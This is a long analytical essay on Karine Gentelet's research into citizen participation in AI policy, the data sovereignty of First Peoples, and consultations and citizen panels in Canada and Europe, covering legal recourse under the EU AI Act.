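# Karine Gentelet on public participation and the inclusion of marginalized groups in AI policy

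## Who Karine Gentelet is and why she wants citizens involved in governing AI

Karine Gentelet is a sociologist and professor at the Université du Québec en Outaouais who studies how digital technology and artificial intelligence affect groups with little say in public decisions. Her central claim is that the people an AI system affects should help decide whether an institution uses it, and on what terms. She came to the subject from work on Indigenous rights. The University of Ottawa's profile of her lists her research interests as the recognition of Indigenous peoples' rights, research ethics in an Indigenous context, the social responsibility of researchers, and the use of AI for social justice. She has worked with Amnesty International since 2007.

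From 2020 to 2022, Gentelet held a research chair on social justice and AI, which the Abeona foundation, the École normale supérieure in Paris and Obvia ran together. Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, is a publicly funded research network in Quebec. ACT, a Canadian research programme on technology and access to justice, reported her appointment as Obvia's scientific director for collaboration with civil society in November 2023. Civil society here means organizations independent of government and business that speak for a group or a public cause. She also leads ACT's work on marginalized groups, meaning groups that public or private bodies have historically dominated, for example through poverty, racism or colonization. That work produced a ten-step guide by Gentelet, Zumstein and Mathieu (2024).

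### Consultation, deliberation and effective participation

Officials use the word "participation" for several different things, and much of Gentelet's argument depends on distinguishing them. Suppose a city housing office plans to buy software that ranks applicants for subsidised flats. If the office publishes the plan, invites comments and then decides for itself, it has held a consultation. If it brings tenants together, gives them the facts, and lets them debate and form proposals, it has organised a deliberation. Deliberation concerns what happens among the participants, and the office may still ignore their proposals.

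Effective participation requires more of the office. It has to involve tenants before it decides to buy anything, let their contribution change the decision, including whether to buy at all, and explain how it used what they told it. Gentelet and Rurka (2024), in *Expanding the Democratic Imaginaries and Empowering Civil Society*, developed similar conditions from interviews with about fifteen organisations about European AI rules. Anna Rurka is an education researcher at Paris Nanterre and a former president of the Council of Europe's conference of NGOs. She and Gentelet want organisations involved at every stage of policy-making, including the earliest, with a space for deliberation and feedback that shows how the final decision was reached. They also want each organisation to have enough time to consult its own members first. They call the whole process "consultation", even where their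 conditions go well beyond it.

A consultation is tokenistic when the organisers hold it for appearance and the answers have no real chance of changing the decision. If the housing office had signed the contract before inviting comments, nothing the tenants wrote could have changed it. Other cases are harder to judge from outside. An office that changes nothing may have weighed every comment and rejected them all for decent reasons, but participants who never hear those reasons cannot tell whether the office seriously considered their comments.

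### The argument of the 2024 essay

Gentelet made her case most concisely in *Needed: Ways for Citizens to Sound the Alarm About AI's Societal Impacts*, a two-page essay published in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* in January 2024. According to Obvia's notice of the essay, it came out of a working group led by Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and society at the University of Southern California. Letters replying to the essay cite it as "Get Citizens' Input on AI Deployments".

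She begins with what she hears at her talks on AI and human rights, whose audiences have included criminologists, schoolteachers, retirees, union members and First Peoples (First Nations, Métis and Inuit). People in all these groups tell her that AI could change their work and lives, but that nobody draws on their experience before an institution deploys a system. Some fear legal action if they protest. Because these people chose to attend a talk on the subject, their accounts show that the complaint arises in very different walks of life, but not how common it is. The premise that they have relevant knowledge is plausible without a survey, since a teacher, for example, knows things about a classroom that a software supplier does not.

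At the time, governments were preparing rules for AI. The European Union planned to set requirements for AI systems according to their use, with hiring, police checks, banking and education in the high-risk category. A Canadian bill took a similar approach, and the US president had called for safety tests with results reported to the government. Gentelet grants that this might be a good first step, but she objects that all of these plans start from harms that experts anticipate, and none has what she calls an "early warning system" for harms that citizens actually experience.

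She argues that that gap matters most for people who are poorly represented in the data. Developers train generative AI on biased datasets, and the models' output then carries the bias into further datasets. She takes an example from a 2021 paper on prediction tools in education. Rural pupils in Brazil are likely to differ from urban ones in their command of the official language and in their access to teaching materials, up-to-date facilities and staff. There is too little data on the learning problems of such groups, so analysts merge them into a larger dataset, where their particular needs are averaged out.

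The Brazilian example supports her argument better than the general remark that some harms are only now emerging. A regulator can order a developer to check whether a tool makes more errors for girls than for boys, provided the data record sex. Nobody can run the same check for rural schooling if the data do not record it, and a regulator is unlikely to think of ordering it. Someone in a rural school would have to notice that the predictions were wrong and have somewhere to report it. This is an inference about what is likely, and Gentelet does not cite a case in which a tool failed rural pupils and local people noticed before the experts did.

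Her work on the pandemic concerns people who are missing from the data altogether. With Alexandra Bahary-Dionne, then a doctoral student in law at the University of Ottawa, she wrote *Les angles morts des réponses technologiques à la pandémie de COVID-19* (2020), a report for Obvia on the blind spots of technological responses to COVID-19. According to ACT's summary, it dealt with the consequences for marginalized populations' access to health care. In a 2021 article the two argued that people who do not use a digital service are invisible to it. A contact-tracing app, for instance, registers only encounters between phones that run it, so a neighbourhood where few people own a suitable phone could look quiet while the virus spreads there. Better statistical treatment of the app's records would not help, because the missing people left no records. An agency has to find them another way, such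 as through organisations that already work with them.

### Her two remedies

Gentelet wants stronger public watchdogs and access to the courts. For Canada, she suggests widening the mandate of an existing office, such as the privacy commissioner's, to include reviewing AI in the public sector. The office would audit datasets, and impact assessments would be mandatory. She expects this to keep citizens informed and reduce the imbalance of power between them and the institutions that deploy AI. She values lawsuits both for the reparations they would bring and as public recognition that citizens have rights companies and governments must respect.

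Neither remedy is participation in the sense defined above. An auditor who examines a dataset acts on citizens' behalf but may never speak to one, and a court usually hears a case after the damage is done. Gentelet's opening complaint was that institutions leave people out before deployment. An impact assessment addresses this only if, while the system can still be changed, the assessors involve the people who will live with it. Guidance from ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, recommends doing this through focus groups with the communities concerned, in accessible formats and with enough information beforehand for people to take part meaningfully. Similarly, an auditor who looks only at the records in a dataset will miss the people Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne were writing about, unless somebody asks who is absent.

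The two remedies do support each other. Plaintiffs need evidence, and audits and assessments are where much of it would come from.

### Whether citizens need expertise

People at Gentelet's talks sometimes tell her that they don't feel entitled to ask about AI because they are not experts. In the essay, she answers that a person can know that being run over is bad without being a mechanic. She concedes that harms from AI will be subtler but maintains that the same reasoning applies.

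It holds for part of the question. Engineers have no special authority on whether a harm is serious, or on whether a faster benefits office is worth more wrongful refusals. The people who bear the consequences have at least as good a claim to be heard on that. But while someone hit by a car knows what hit them, someone who gets a letter refusing a benefit may not know that an algorithm was involved, let alone whether it was at fault. A human clerk might have refused the same claim under the same rules. Some harms are not visible in any single case. If a system wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another, each refused applicant sees one refusal, and only someone with access to many files can see the pattern.

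The analogy supports citizens' right to judge AI's effects but does little to show that they can detect them. To do that, they need to learn that a system was used and have someone compare cases, which is the best argument for her watchdogs. An early warning system that relied only on individual reports would be limited for the same reason. Community organisations are better placed to detect these effects, because a housing or welfare group that sees two hundred refusals a year may notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

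### Two published responses

The magazine printed two replies in spring 2024 under the title *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation*. One is by Nathalie Guay, executive director of the Observatoire québécois des inégalités in Montreal, who is named in the magazine's print *Forum* (2024). The other is by a senior policy counsel at the Center for Law and Social Policy, an American anti-poverty organisation. The writer is almost certainly Clarence Okoh, since the job and the Florida campaign described in the letter match those in the *Written statement of Clarence Okoh* to a US civil rights advisory committee.

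Guay agrees with Gentelet and shifts the focus from individual citizens to organised groups. In Quebec, she writes, groups that work with poor or vulnerable people play only a marginal part in consultations and deliberations on AI. She thinks their knowledge could be used throughout development, to question a system's goals, look for bias in training data, and test whether applications fit the lives of the people concerned. Money is often the obstacle, and research projects frequently require in-kind contributions from such groups before they can take part. Training is also scarce. In a survey by Imagine Canada, a national charity, 61% of responding charities said they did not understand AI's potential applications in their sector.

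That figure complicates the mechanic reply. A charity can describe what happened to its clients without understanding AI, but it needs some idea of where AI might be in use before it can ask a ministry the right question. Inviting organisations to take part without giving them funds and training would favour those that already have a policy department.

In his letter, Okoh examines how the second remedy, access to courts, has worked in the United States. He cites reporting by *WIRED* that nearly 12 million Americans live in neighbourhoods where police have installed AI audio sensors to detect gunshots, and that an estimated 70% of those residents are Black or Hispanic. Community leaders in Baltimore won a federal lawsuit that ended an aerial surveillance programme, which had recorded the movements of nearly 90% of the city's 585,000 residents. In Pasco County, Florida, a coalition successfully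 petitioned the US Department of Justice to end grant funding for a predictive policing programme. Both campaigns stopped a harmful practice, but Okoh writes that neither achieved the "rightful reparations" Gentelet hoped for, because existing law does not provide redress on the scale that these systems require.

The two cases also show that people could act without any law written for AI. But those who acted were organised coalitions, and the programmes they opposed had become publicly known, so the cases are little evidence of how one person with a refusal letter would fare.

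### Legal recourse in late 2026

In early 2024, Gentelet wrote that AI regulatory schemes gave ordinary people "few (if any)" direct legal recourses. That claim now needs qualifying for the European Union, whose AI Act became law some months later and includes a right to complain and a right to an explanation, although neither leads to compensation.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The law firm Steptoe, in *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, interprets this as requiring no personal stake, so a community group could complain about a system that had never affected its own staff. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not require it to remedy any harm to the complainant.

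The European Commission has opened an online form, the *AI Act complaints tool*, for complaints about systems that only its AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Police and border systems fall outside the Office's exclusive remit (Cuatrecasas, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), so complaints about them belong with other authorities. Complainants must give their identity and contact details. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially, but people who fear reprisals, including some in Gentelet's audiences, may still hesitate to complain. Only people with a professional connection to the provider or deployer can use an anonymous channel.

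The right to an explanation comes closer to the case of the refused benefit. Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation that based a decision on an AI system's output what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right has applied since 2 August 2026.

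Six days earlier, however, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had come into force. It postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, and other existing systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. It is unsettled whether anyone can rely on Article 86 in the meantime, because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. They also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, so a benefit claimant may have a right to an explanation even though nobody is required under the Act to tell her about the system. To claim damages, she would have to use other law, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Steptoe describes the AI Act's rights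 as limited in comparison.

The Canadian bill Gentelet referred to died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a new AI strategy and a privacy bill, among other measures that Karadeglija (2026) lists in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. The privacy bill, C-36, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses and create a regulator able to impose fines of C$25 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing*. It would also recognise privacy as a fundamental right and let people request the deletion of their data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Its limits on surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set what each customer pays, are unlikely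 to apply before 2028, according to The Canadian Press' report on those rules (2026).

*How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (Global News, 2026) describes a planned federal regulator for online safety and privacy, which has drawn both praise and concern from experts. It resembles the stronger watchdog Gentelet asked for, but she wanted one that would audit AI in the public sector, and it isn't clear that replacing a business privacy law would provide that. Her 2024 description still largely fits the situation of Canadians who want to challenge a government algorithm.

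It also fits American federal policy. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the safety tests, which had never given private persons rights they could enforce in court. Americans still depend on older laws like the one the Baltimore plaintiffs used.

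## Digital projects run by marginalized groups and First Peoples

Some groups have built their own digital tools instead of waiting for help from a regulator or a court. Between 2019 and 2022, Gentelet studied such projects with two research assistants, Bahary-Dionne and Lily-Canelle Mathieu, a doctoral student in anthropology at McGill University. They wanted to know why marginalized groups turn to digital technology and AI, and how these groups govern the tools they make.

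### What the projects do

Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne describe their study in *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a tool for social justice*, a brief for Obvia. From 2019 to 2021, they searched the web in English and French for active projects that marginalized groups had developed for their own benefit and that used AI or other digital technology for social justice. They then held about a dozen semi-structured interviews with people involved in some of the projects. The brief names seventeen countries, including Bolivia, Cameroon, India and New Zealand. People started the projects in response to problems such as killings of women, land claims, pollution and the disappearance of languages.

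The team found these main uses, and most projects combined several:

- Documenting injustice: a group collects data, often in large quantities, to prove that a harm is systematic.
- Watching the authorities: citizens monitor what officials or companies do and spend, which researchers call counter-surveillance or "sousveillance".
- Redrawing maps: a group makes its own maps to correct official ones that misrepresent its territory.
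- Popular education: people learn how digital surveillance harms them, or what they can do with open data.
- Controlling data: a group builds its own database, or regains control of records that others extracted from it.
- Taking part in design: members decide how a tool should work, and the developers act as facilitators.

By documenting injustice, a group can find patterns that a person with one refusal letter would miss. This work doesn't require AI, and the brief's examples are mostly tools such as mobile apps, maps and information-sharing platforms. The study is therefore better evidence of how groups govern digital projects in general than of how they govern AI.

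Its central finding is that communities should share in governing the tools and making decisions, "not just in consultations". The team also reports that the projects gained the trust of the people they served and responded to local needs. Some groups chose to avoid certain institutions altogether. The French edition, *Le numérique et l'intelligence artificielle comme outil de justice sociale*, describes this more mildly as a wish to choose which institutional partners to include.

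The selection of projects partly explains the central finding. People who are content to answer a consultation seldom start a project of their own, so a search for projects "by and for" marginalized groups will mostly turn up people who want control. The study shows that such groups exist in many countries and can run things themselves, but not how common the wish for control is. Because the team included only projects that were still running, it also missed those that had run out of money or fallen apart. Institutions might have learned the most from those about the money and effort self-government takes.

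The finding about trust also needs care, because the interviewees were involved in the projects and may overestimate how much their community trusts them. The team did not compare these projects with similar ones run by a ministry or a company, so it is hard to know whether community control produced the trust. They found their sample largely through a search engine, so they would have had difficulty finding a Bolivian group that publishes only in Spanish, or one that avoids attention because the police watch it.

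The full academic account is *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment* (2026), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Communication*. In it, Gentelet, Mathieu and Bahary-Dionne examine how the projects express communities' own values and ways of knowing. According to Obvia's summary, they find that the projects help people challenge exclusion, take part in politics and assert data sovereignty, which is a people's right to control how others collect, hold and use data about them. They call the study exploratory. The article is not open access, and the Cyberjustice Laboratory (2026), in *New article from Karine Gentelet*, directs readers without a subscription to the Obvia brief.

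### Why First Peoples want control of their data

Of the groups in this body of work, First Peoples have been developing an argument for data sovereignty the longest. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne (2021) set it out in *Stratégies des Premiers Peuples au Canada concernant les données numériques*, an article based on the first year of searching for projects and on earlier scholarship. They write as allies of First Peoples and do not claim to speak for them. All the projects they had found sought some form of control over data, but those run by First Peoples stood out for their concern with land. Some collect large amounts of data on how people use a territory, or evidence of damage to sites by logging, oil or mining companies.

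The article names none of these projects because its authors had not yet signed research agreements with the groups behind them. This follows from the authors' views on consent, but it also means readers cannot look up a project and check the description.

Much of the argument is historical. From the start of colonization, explorers, government agents, prospectors and academics gathered information about Indigenous peoples, and the state used it to control them. For example, colonizers took the fact that some peoples were nomadic as proof that they did not occupy their land, and used this to justify giving it to settlers. More recently, Statistics Canada's categories failed to capture the identities of many Indigenous people in cities, including some with no formal tie to a reserve. Some communities assert their sovereignty by refusing to take part in the census, but officials and researchers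 still use the incomplete results.

A community that has refused the census is missing from the data by choice, unlike people whom a contact-tracing app misses because they lack a suitable phone. An agency could do more to reach those people, but if it uses other files to fill in the community's missing data, it overrides the community's decision. More accurate data might even leave the community worse off if the agency uses them for something the community opposes, so inclusion in someone else's system is not enough. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne see control of data as part of self-determination, a people's right to govern itself.

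They also draw on Indigenous philosophies in which a person exists through relations with other people, animals and the land, and should take in proportion to what they give. If data are part of these relations, anyone who uses the data has obligations to the people described, even after their names are removed. The authors present this as a possible basis for governing digital data, but describe no existing system that uses it.

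Their strongest evidence comes from academic research, where Indigenous organisations have drawn up protocols for studies of their communities. Under these protocols, a community signs a formal agreement with researchers, takes part in the study from planning to publication, and sets conditions for the data. The main Canadian funding agencies support the protocols, which gives researchers a practical reason to follow them. But the protocols generally cover only academic and public-sector research. A company that copies recordings of an Indigenous language from the internet doesn't depend on research grants, so it lacks that reason to comply.

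First Nations organisations also developed a more general standard, the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. According to Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, this work lasted from the early 2000s to 2014. A health survey in one community shows what each principle requires.

| Principle | Meaning | In a community health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A community owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns personal information | The results belong to the community, even if a university paid for the survey |
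| Control | It has authority over every stage, from collection to use | It can reject a question, or a new use of the answers |
| Access | It can obtain data about itself wherever they are, and decides who else may see them | Its health service can get the file from a ministry |
| Possession | It physically holds the data, or chooses who does | The file sits on a server that the community or its chosen custodian runs |

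Possession matters because a ministry with the only copy of a file can delay access or reuse the data without asking. Governments and universities already hold many such files. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) therefore wrote *Le respect de la souveraineté des données des Premières Nations* for records managers, and discusses how their profession can support data sovereignty.

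AI makes possessing data a weaker safeguard. A developer who has trained a model on a community's recordings can return every recording and keep the model, so the community's consent matters most before training begins. OCAP is a First Nations standard and does not cover Inuit or Métis, although Gentelet's term "First Peoples" includes them.

### First Nations' own positions on AI

In 2021 Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne predicted that First Peoples would soon develop rules specifically for digital data. First Nations organisations adopted two statements on AI in 2025, and Gentelet contributed to the regional one.

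*The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador* offers guidelines on digital and AI ethics modelled on First Nations' experience with research ethics. Obvia lists Gentelet and Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh as its authors, but the guidelines express the shared view of a working group that included Gentelet. Gros-Louis McHugh manages research at the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission. As groundwork for the guidelines, she and Gentelet had helped compile *Digital and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2024), a reading list for the commission. The University of Ottawa, which supported work on the list, describes it as a tool for First Nations communities assessing ethical principles for AI.

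The commission (FNQLHSSC) stresses that the guidelines are voluntary. Communities may adapt them, and governments, universities and developers may use them as a reference. This respects each nation's freedom to decide for itself, but it also means that software companies can ignore the guidelines.

On 3 December 2025, chiefs meeting in Ottawa adopted by consensus the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They object that outside researchers have taken First Nations knowledge and data for profit, and in some cases have made products that misrepresent their languages and cultures. They are also concerned about the water and electricity that data centres consume. They want rules based on OCAP that would make AI systems transparent and guarantee payment for the use of First Nations data and knowledge. They also see benefits in AI,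 and ask for dedicated funding for First Nations-led projects to revitalise languages.

The chiefs' strongest demand concerns public services. They call on the federal government to obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any First Nation that its use of AI in services may affect. One of their examples is Jordan's Principle, the rule that First Nations children must get the public services they need without waiting for governments to settle who pays. Under the chiefs' terms, officials would need consent before using AI software to sort requests for those services. The resolution binds the Assembly's own staff and committees, but not the federal government.

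The chiefs had reason to think that consultation would not be enough. In October 2025 the government had invited comments on its planned AI strategy, but the Assembly had no seat on the task force advising on it. The resolution set December 2026 as the deadline for a First Nations strategy. Aldane (2026) reports in *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* that Ottawa published its own in June. A First Nations strategy delivered at the deadline could therefore influence only how the government carries out its plans. The parliamentary channel CPAC reports in *IA et désinformation* that Indigenous leaders in Canada have also demanded sovereignty over their data, amid growing concern about AI and disinformation. The United Nations' expert body on Indigenous rights has produced a study and formal advice on Indigenous peoples' right to data (United Nations,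 2025).

### The ten-step guide

The guide by Gentelet and colleagues draws on the study of community projects to give instructions to institutions planning AI tools for access to justice. In an invented case that shows how the steps would work, a legal-aid office with three lawyers serves seasonal farm workers from Guatemala. The office wants software that ranks the workers' messages by urgency, so that the lawyers can answer the worst cases first.

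The office first identifies the group that the tool may affect and the history of discrimination behind its situation (step 1). It plans a model specifically for this group (step 2), then audits the data to check that they adequately represent it (step 3). Suppose the workers' permits tie them to a single employer, and few have dared to complain. The office's old files would then contain hardly any of their cases, and software trained on those files would learn to judge urgency from other clients' cases.

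Before designing anything, the office consults representatives of the workers about their needs and values (step 4). They might say they most fear being sent home before a lawyer has read the message. The office then sets up a citizen steering committee, a standing group of community members that takes part in decisions throughout the project (step 5). The committee has to reflect the community's makeup and how it functions. Here that might mean including women, speakers of Mayan languages and workers from several farms.

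The committee stays involved through development and deployment (step 6), and the office must take its views into account even when they depart from the project's original aims (step 7). The committee could change the tool most at this stage. The office wanted a shorter queue, but the committee might prefer an app in which workers record their hours and injuries as evidence for any dispute. Under step 7, the office could not dismiss this idea as outside the project.

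The guide's principles also include the right to exclude partners because of past discrimination and the right to withdraw. The committee could refuse the growers' association's funding for the app. If the office could not promise to withhold the workers' messages from the immigration authorities, the workers could withdraw, which would probably end a tool that depended on those messages.

Once the tool is running, the committee monitors its effects and the office makes corrections (step 8). The committee might find that the software ranks messages in Mam, a Mayan language, last, and ask the office to switch off the ranking until it is fixed. The office also gives the community the means to take over the technology, such as open software or training (step 9). If another office wants to use the tool for domestic workers, it reassesses the tool and the participation procedure for that group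 (step 10), because the farm workers' committee can't speak for people in a different situation.

The order of the steps is a weakness. At step 1, someone already intends to deploy an AI tool, but the community's representatives don't speak until step 4. By then the office has chosen the problem and judged its own data. In an annex, Gentelet and colleagues ask whether a social, economic or political response should come before a technological one. But none of the steps involves asking the community that question, even though the farm workers might well prefer a fourth lawyer to an AI tool.

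### What the guide leaves open

Communities are often divided, and the guide does not settle who speaks for them. A committee that mirrors the farm workers' existing structure might be full of crew leaders, who have the most influence and may also be the people other workers want to complain about. An election could favour the largest farm. If the office picks the members, it can choose people who will agree with it. First Nations face a similar problem between levels of government. Grantham and Plante, in *Toward Information Governance by and for First Nations in Quebec*, seek a collective vision that respects local autonomy, and the chiefs' resolution provides that a national strategy should not hinder regional or local ones.

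The guide also has no provision for paying committee members or replacing lost wages, although taking part at every stage could mean years of meetings. Farm workers paid by the hour would find it harder to attend than the staff of an established organisation. Guay's complaint that research projects expect in-kind contributions from community groups applies here too. The training in step 9 and software maintenance after the office's handover also cost money.

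Most important, the guide does not specify whether the committee has a veto. Gentelet and colleagues want it to have effective power in decisions, but an office can "take into account" an objection and still proceed. The right of withdrawal doesn't fully solve this problem. If the ranking software could run on messages the office already holds, the committee could leave and withhold its approval, but the office could still rank the workers who wrote them.

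The chiefs' demand for prior consent comes closer to a veto, and OCAP would also give a community control of the data. Both work best for a people with institutions that can give or refuse consent on its behalf. The farm workers have no such institution, and if the legal-aid office creates one, the office also decides how much power it has.

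## Consultations and citizen panels in Europe

A government writing AI rules for millions of people can hear from only a few of them, so it usually consults organisations that speak for some of them or recruits a few dozen citizens to deliberate. Gentelet has studied how institutions consult organisations. She has done less work on citizen panels, but contributed to a note in which Obvia presents several as examples.

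### What organisations need from a consultation

*Élargir les imaginaires démocratiques et renforcer la société civile*, the French edition of Gentelet and Rurka's four-part 2024 guidelines, draws on research they began in 2021, when two European institutions were preparing AI rules. The European Commission invited comments on a policy paper in 2020 and later on the draft AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, sought views for what became an international treaty on AI. Gentelet and Rurka interviewed about fifteen organisations that had taken part in these consultations and volunteered for the study. The semi-structured interviews followed a list of topics but left the answers open.

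The opening part addresses the organisations' own voice and power. Gentelet and Rurka remind them that digital rights are human rights, which officials may not set aside to save time, and that international texts already recognise their role in debates on AI. They also encourage organisations to share what they learn and to use open letters, petitions and demonstrations as well as the official channel. Using these other channels helps organisations raise questions that the organiser of a consultation leaves out. For example, a questionnaire on how accurate police emotion-recognition software should be gives respondents no way to say that the police should not use it.

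The organiser should publish its selection criteria before the consultation starts, give reasons for them, and send them to every organisation that might be interested. The final list has to include some small organisations and a range of opinions, because officials otherwise tend to invite groups they already know or those likely to agree with them. Participating organisations should then help set the issues, deadlines and aims, and have a named official they can reach at any stage.

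The third part deals with methods, tools and access. All parties agree on the methods, such as workshops, focus groups or public hearings, and decide together whether to use a digital platform. The organiser tests the platform with everyone and offers alternatives that don't depend on one. It also avoids needlessly technical language and gives organisations time to consult their members. Without these conditions, a consultation may be formally open to everyone but exclude some groups in practice. For example, a tenants' group with two employees and monthly member meetings can hardly agree on a reply to a hundred-page draft in three weeks.

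Finally, the parties sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out everyone's role, responsibilities and expectations. It covers conflicts of interest and how the organiser will report back during and after the consultation, including on how it used the results in its decisions. The memorandum is meant to ensure that contributions receive a reply and to prevent later disputes over what the organiser promised.

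The memorandum may be the most useful of these ideas, because an official who has to write down what is still open to change can't easily hold a consultation on a settled question. But the guidelines set no penalty for breaking it. An institution could also sign and honour a memorandum that offers very little influence, although organisations would at least know this before spending weeks on a submission.

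The evidence behind the framework is hard to assess. Gentelet and Rurka present recommendations without quoting the interviews or counting the answers, so a reader can't tell whether two organisations or fourteen wanted a written agreement. They interviewed only people who had managed to take part, which leaves out groups that never heard of the consultations or had nobody free to respond. The rules on access should help those groups most. No one appears to have compared a consultation that followed the guidelines with one that did not, so it is unknown whether the guidelines change decisions.

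### People who belong to no organisation

Gentelet and Rurka consider civil society organisations broadly representative, but this is doubtful for people who have never joined one. A delivery rider who doesn't belong to a union can't vote out union leaders or correct what they tell the Commission, and he doesn't benefit when organisations get time to consult their members.

How much this matters depends on what an organisation claims. If a digital rights group shows that a border system misinterprets speech in certain accents, its evidence counts whether or not anyone elected the group. If it tells officials that migrants would accept the system as long as a human checked the results, it needs to have asked migrants, including some it doesn't normally work with. An organisation may still be the only safe way for some people to be heard. Someone without residence papers takes a risk by speaking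 at a public hearing, but a support group can describe her case without naming her.

### The open letter before the Paris summit

Gentelet joined organisations, academics and experts in signing *Global AI governance* (2025), an open letter initiated by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. It was published on 5 February 2025, days before heads of state and business leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The signatories complained that civil society is typically heard only after decisions have been taken. Even at that late stage, they wrote, nobody knew which organisations would be invited to the summit or what part they would have.

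They asked for open and public selection, including places for less established organisations, and for a duty to respond to contributions. Both requests match the guidelines. They also asked for dedicated funding, which goes beyond the guidelines. Gentelet and Rurka warn that designing a consultation and making it accessible may take extra time and resources, but they do not require the organiser to pay the organisations' costs.

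The letter states a position and does not document any consultation in which officials ignored what they heard. Some signatories work for organisations that could receive the funding, but this is no reason to dismiss the request, since Guay described the same shortage among community groups in Quebec. The wording on the duty to respond is weaker than its title, because the signatories ask summit participants only to "encourage" clear mechanisms for feedback.

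### The Belgian panel

Recruiting citizens directly is one way to reach people who don't belong to any organisation. Obvia's *Participation citoyenne et gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025), a briefing note for public bodies written with contributions from Gentelet and her colleague Lyne Nantel, gives Belgium, Rennes and Montpellier as examples.

Belgium held its panel in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, sent 16,200 invitations. It chose 60 of the 1,070 people who agreed to take part, to reflect the population by gender, age, language, profession and other criteria. They met in Brussels over three weekends.

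The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) describes in the panel's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, how participants with young children had childcare, those from far away had hotel rooms, and everyone could speak their own language. All 60 attended the start and only three dropped out. People with little schooling were still somewhat underrepresented, as ten members had no more than lower secondary education, while the organisers' targets implied about thirteen.

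A closer match to the population would not have solved the problem for marginalized groups. A group that makes up 3% of the population can expect about two seats out of sixty, and its members may find it hard to persuade the other fifty-eight. All the members were also Belgian nationals, so the panel included no asylum seekers, even though governments use AI at borders. A citizen steering committee, by contrast, is designed to give seats to the people a particular system will affect.

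The participants tried out or watched fifteen AI applications, questioned experts, and chose their own themes. They produced nine key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that a human should always be involved in decisions. They also considered deepfakes a serious threat to democracy and, according to the ministry, wanted the AI Act to place deepfakes in a higher risk category.

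Over the course of the panel, participants' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers see this as evidence that panels transform those who take part. The change could equally reflect which experts the participants heard, and no comparison group heard different ones.

The political researchers Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it served mainly to build support for existing policy. They call this "citizenwashing", which is similar to tokenistic consultation. They also give reasons to suspect the choice of experts. By their account, the more than 40 experts came largely from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. They report that the organisers worried that participants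 had become too critical of AI and changed the line-up for the last weekend to restore the balance. When one participant pointed out that a discussion of military AI had left out Israel's use of it against Palestinians, a moderator cut the comment short.

These observations are specific and damaging, but Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they describe the panel's economic proposals as dominated by calls for private investment and low taxes. The participants also wrote that monopolies in AI give a few companies too much power, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. The organisers influenced the discussion, but participants still reached some conclusions that large technology companies would dislike.

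The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act eleven weeks before the panel first met, so the panel came too late to influence the main law on its subject. The organisers asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, partly because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. This choice also made it harder to check whether anyone had followed the panel's advice. According to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the prime minister said at the closing event that the outcomes "can feed into" EU policies. Neither the ministry nor Petit and Oleart name a decision that the panel changed, although the participants had made follow-up one of their main demands.

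### Rennes and Montpellier

The two French cities gave citizens a more specific task. Rennes began with a dispute over 5G mobile networks. France's national commission for public debate (CNDP, 2021) describes a mission that brought residents and city councillors together under a chairman who took no part in the debates. According to *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique* (Nantel, 2025), one recommendation from the mission led the city to create a standing citizen council on digital policy in 2022. Its thirty members, residents selected by lot, give opinions on subjects that the city proposes or that they choose themselves.

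A standing council that chooses its own subjects has an advantage over a one-off panel, because its members can raise a problem before officials think to ask about it. The council can also return to a subject and find out what the city did with its advice.

One result appears in Rennes Métropole's *La donnée au service du territoire*, the data strategy that the Rennes authorities drew up between September 2023 and October 2024. The authorities promise not to use residents' data for commercial purposes or pass it on for such purposes, and they credit the proposal to the council. Gentelet and Rurka ask for this kind of feedback, since anyone can trace the commitment to the people who suggested it. But the same document gives a ban on commercial use as an example under the authorities' own data protection policy, so the council may have endorsed an existing rule instead of adding a new one.

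The strategy makes no specific commitments on how the city uses AI, apart from a promise to write an AI strategy. It also drew on an online consultation and on proposals from a separate group of 17 volunteers, which are marked in the text. More than 1,000 people visited the consultation's pages, but it received only 40 contributions. Rennes Métropole took this as a sign that people were interested but found the subject difficult.

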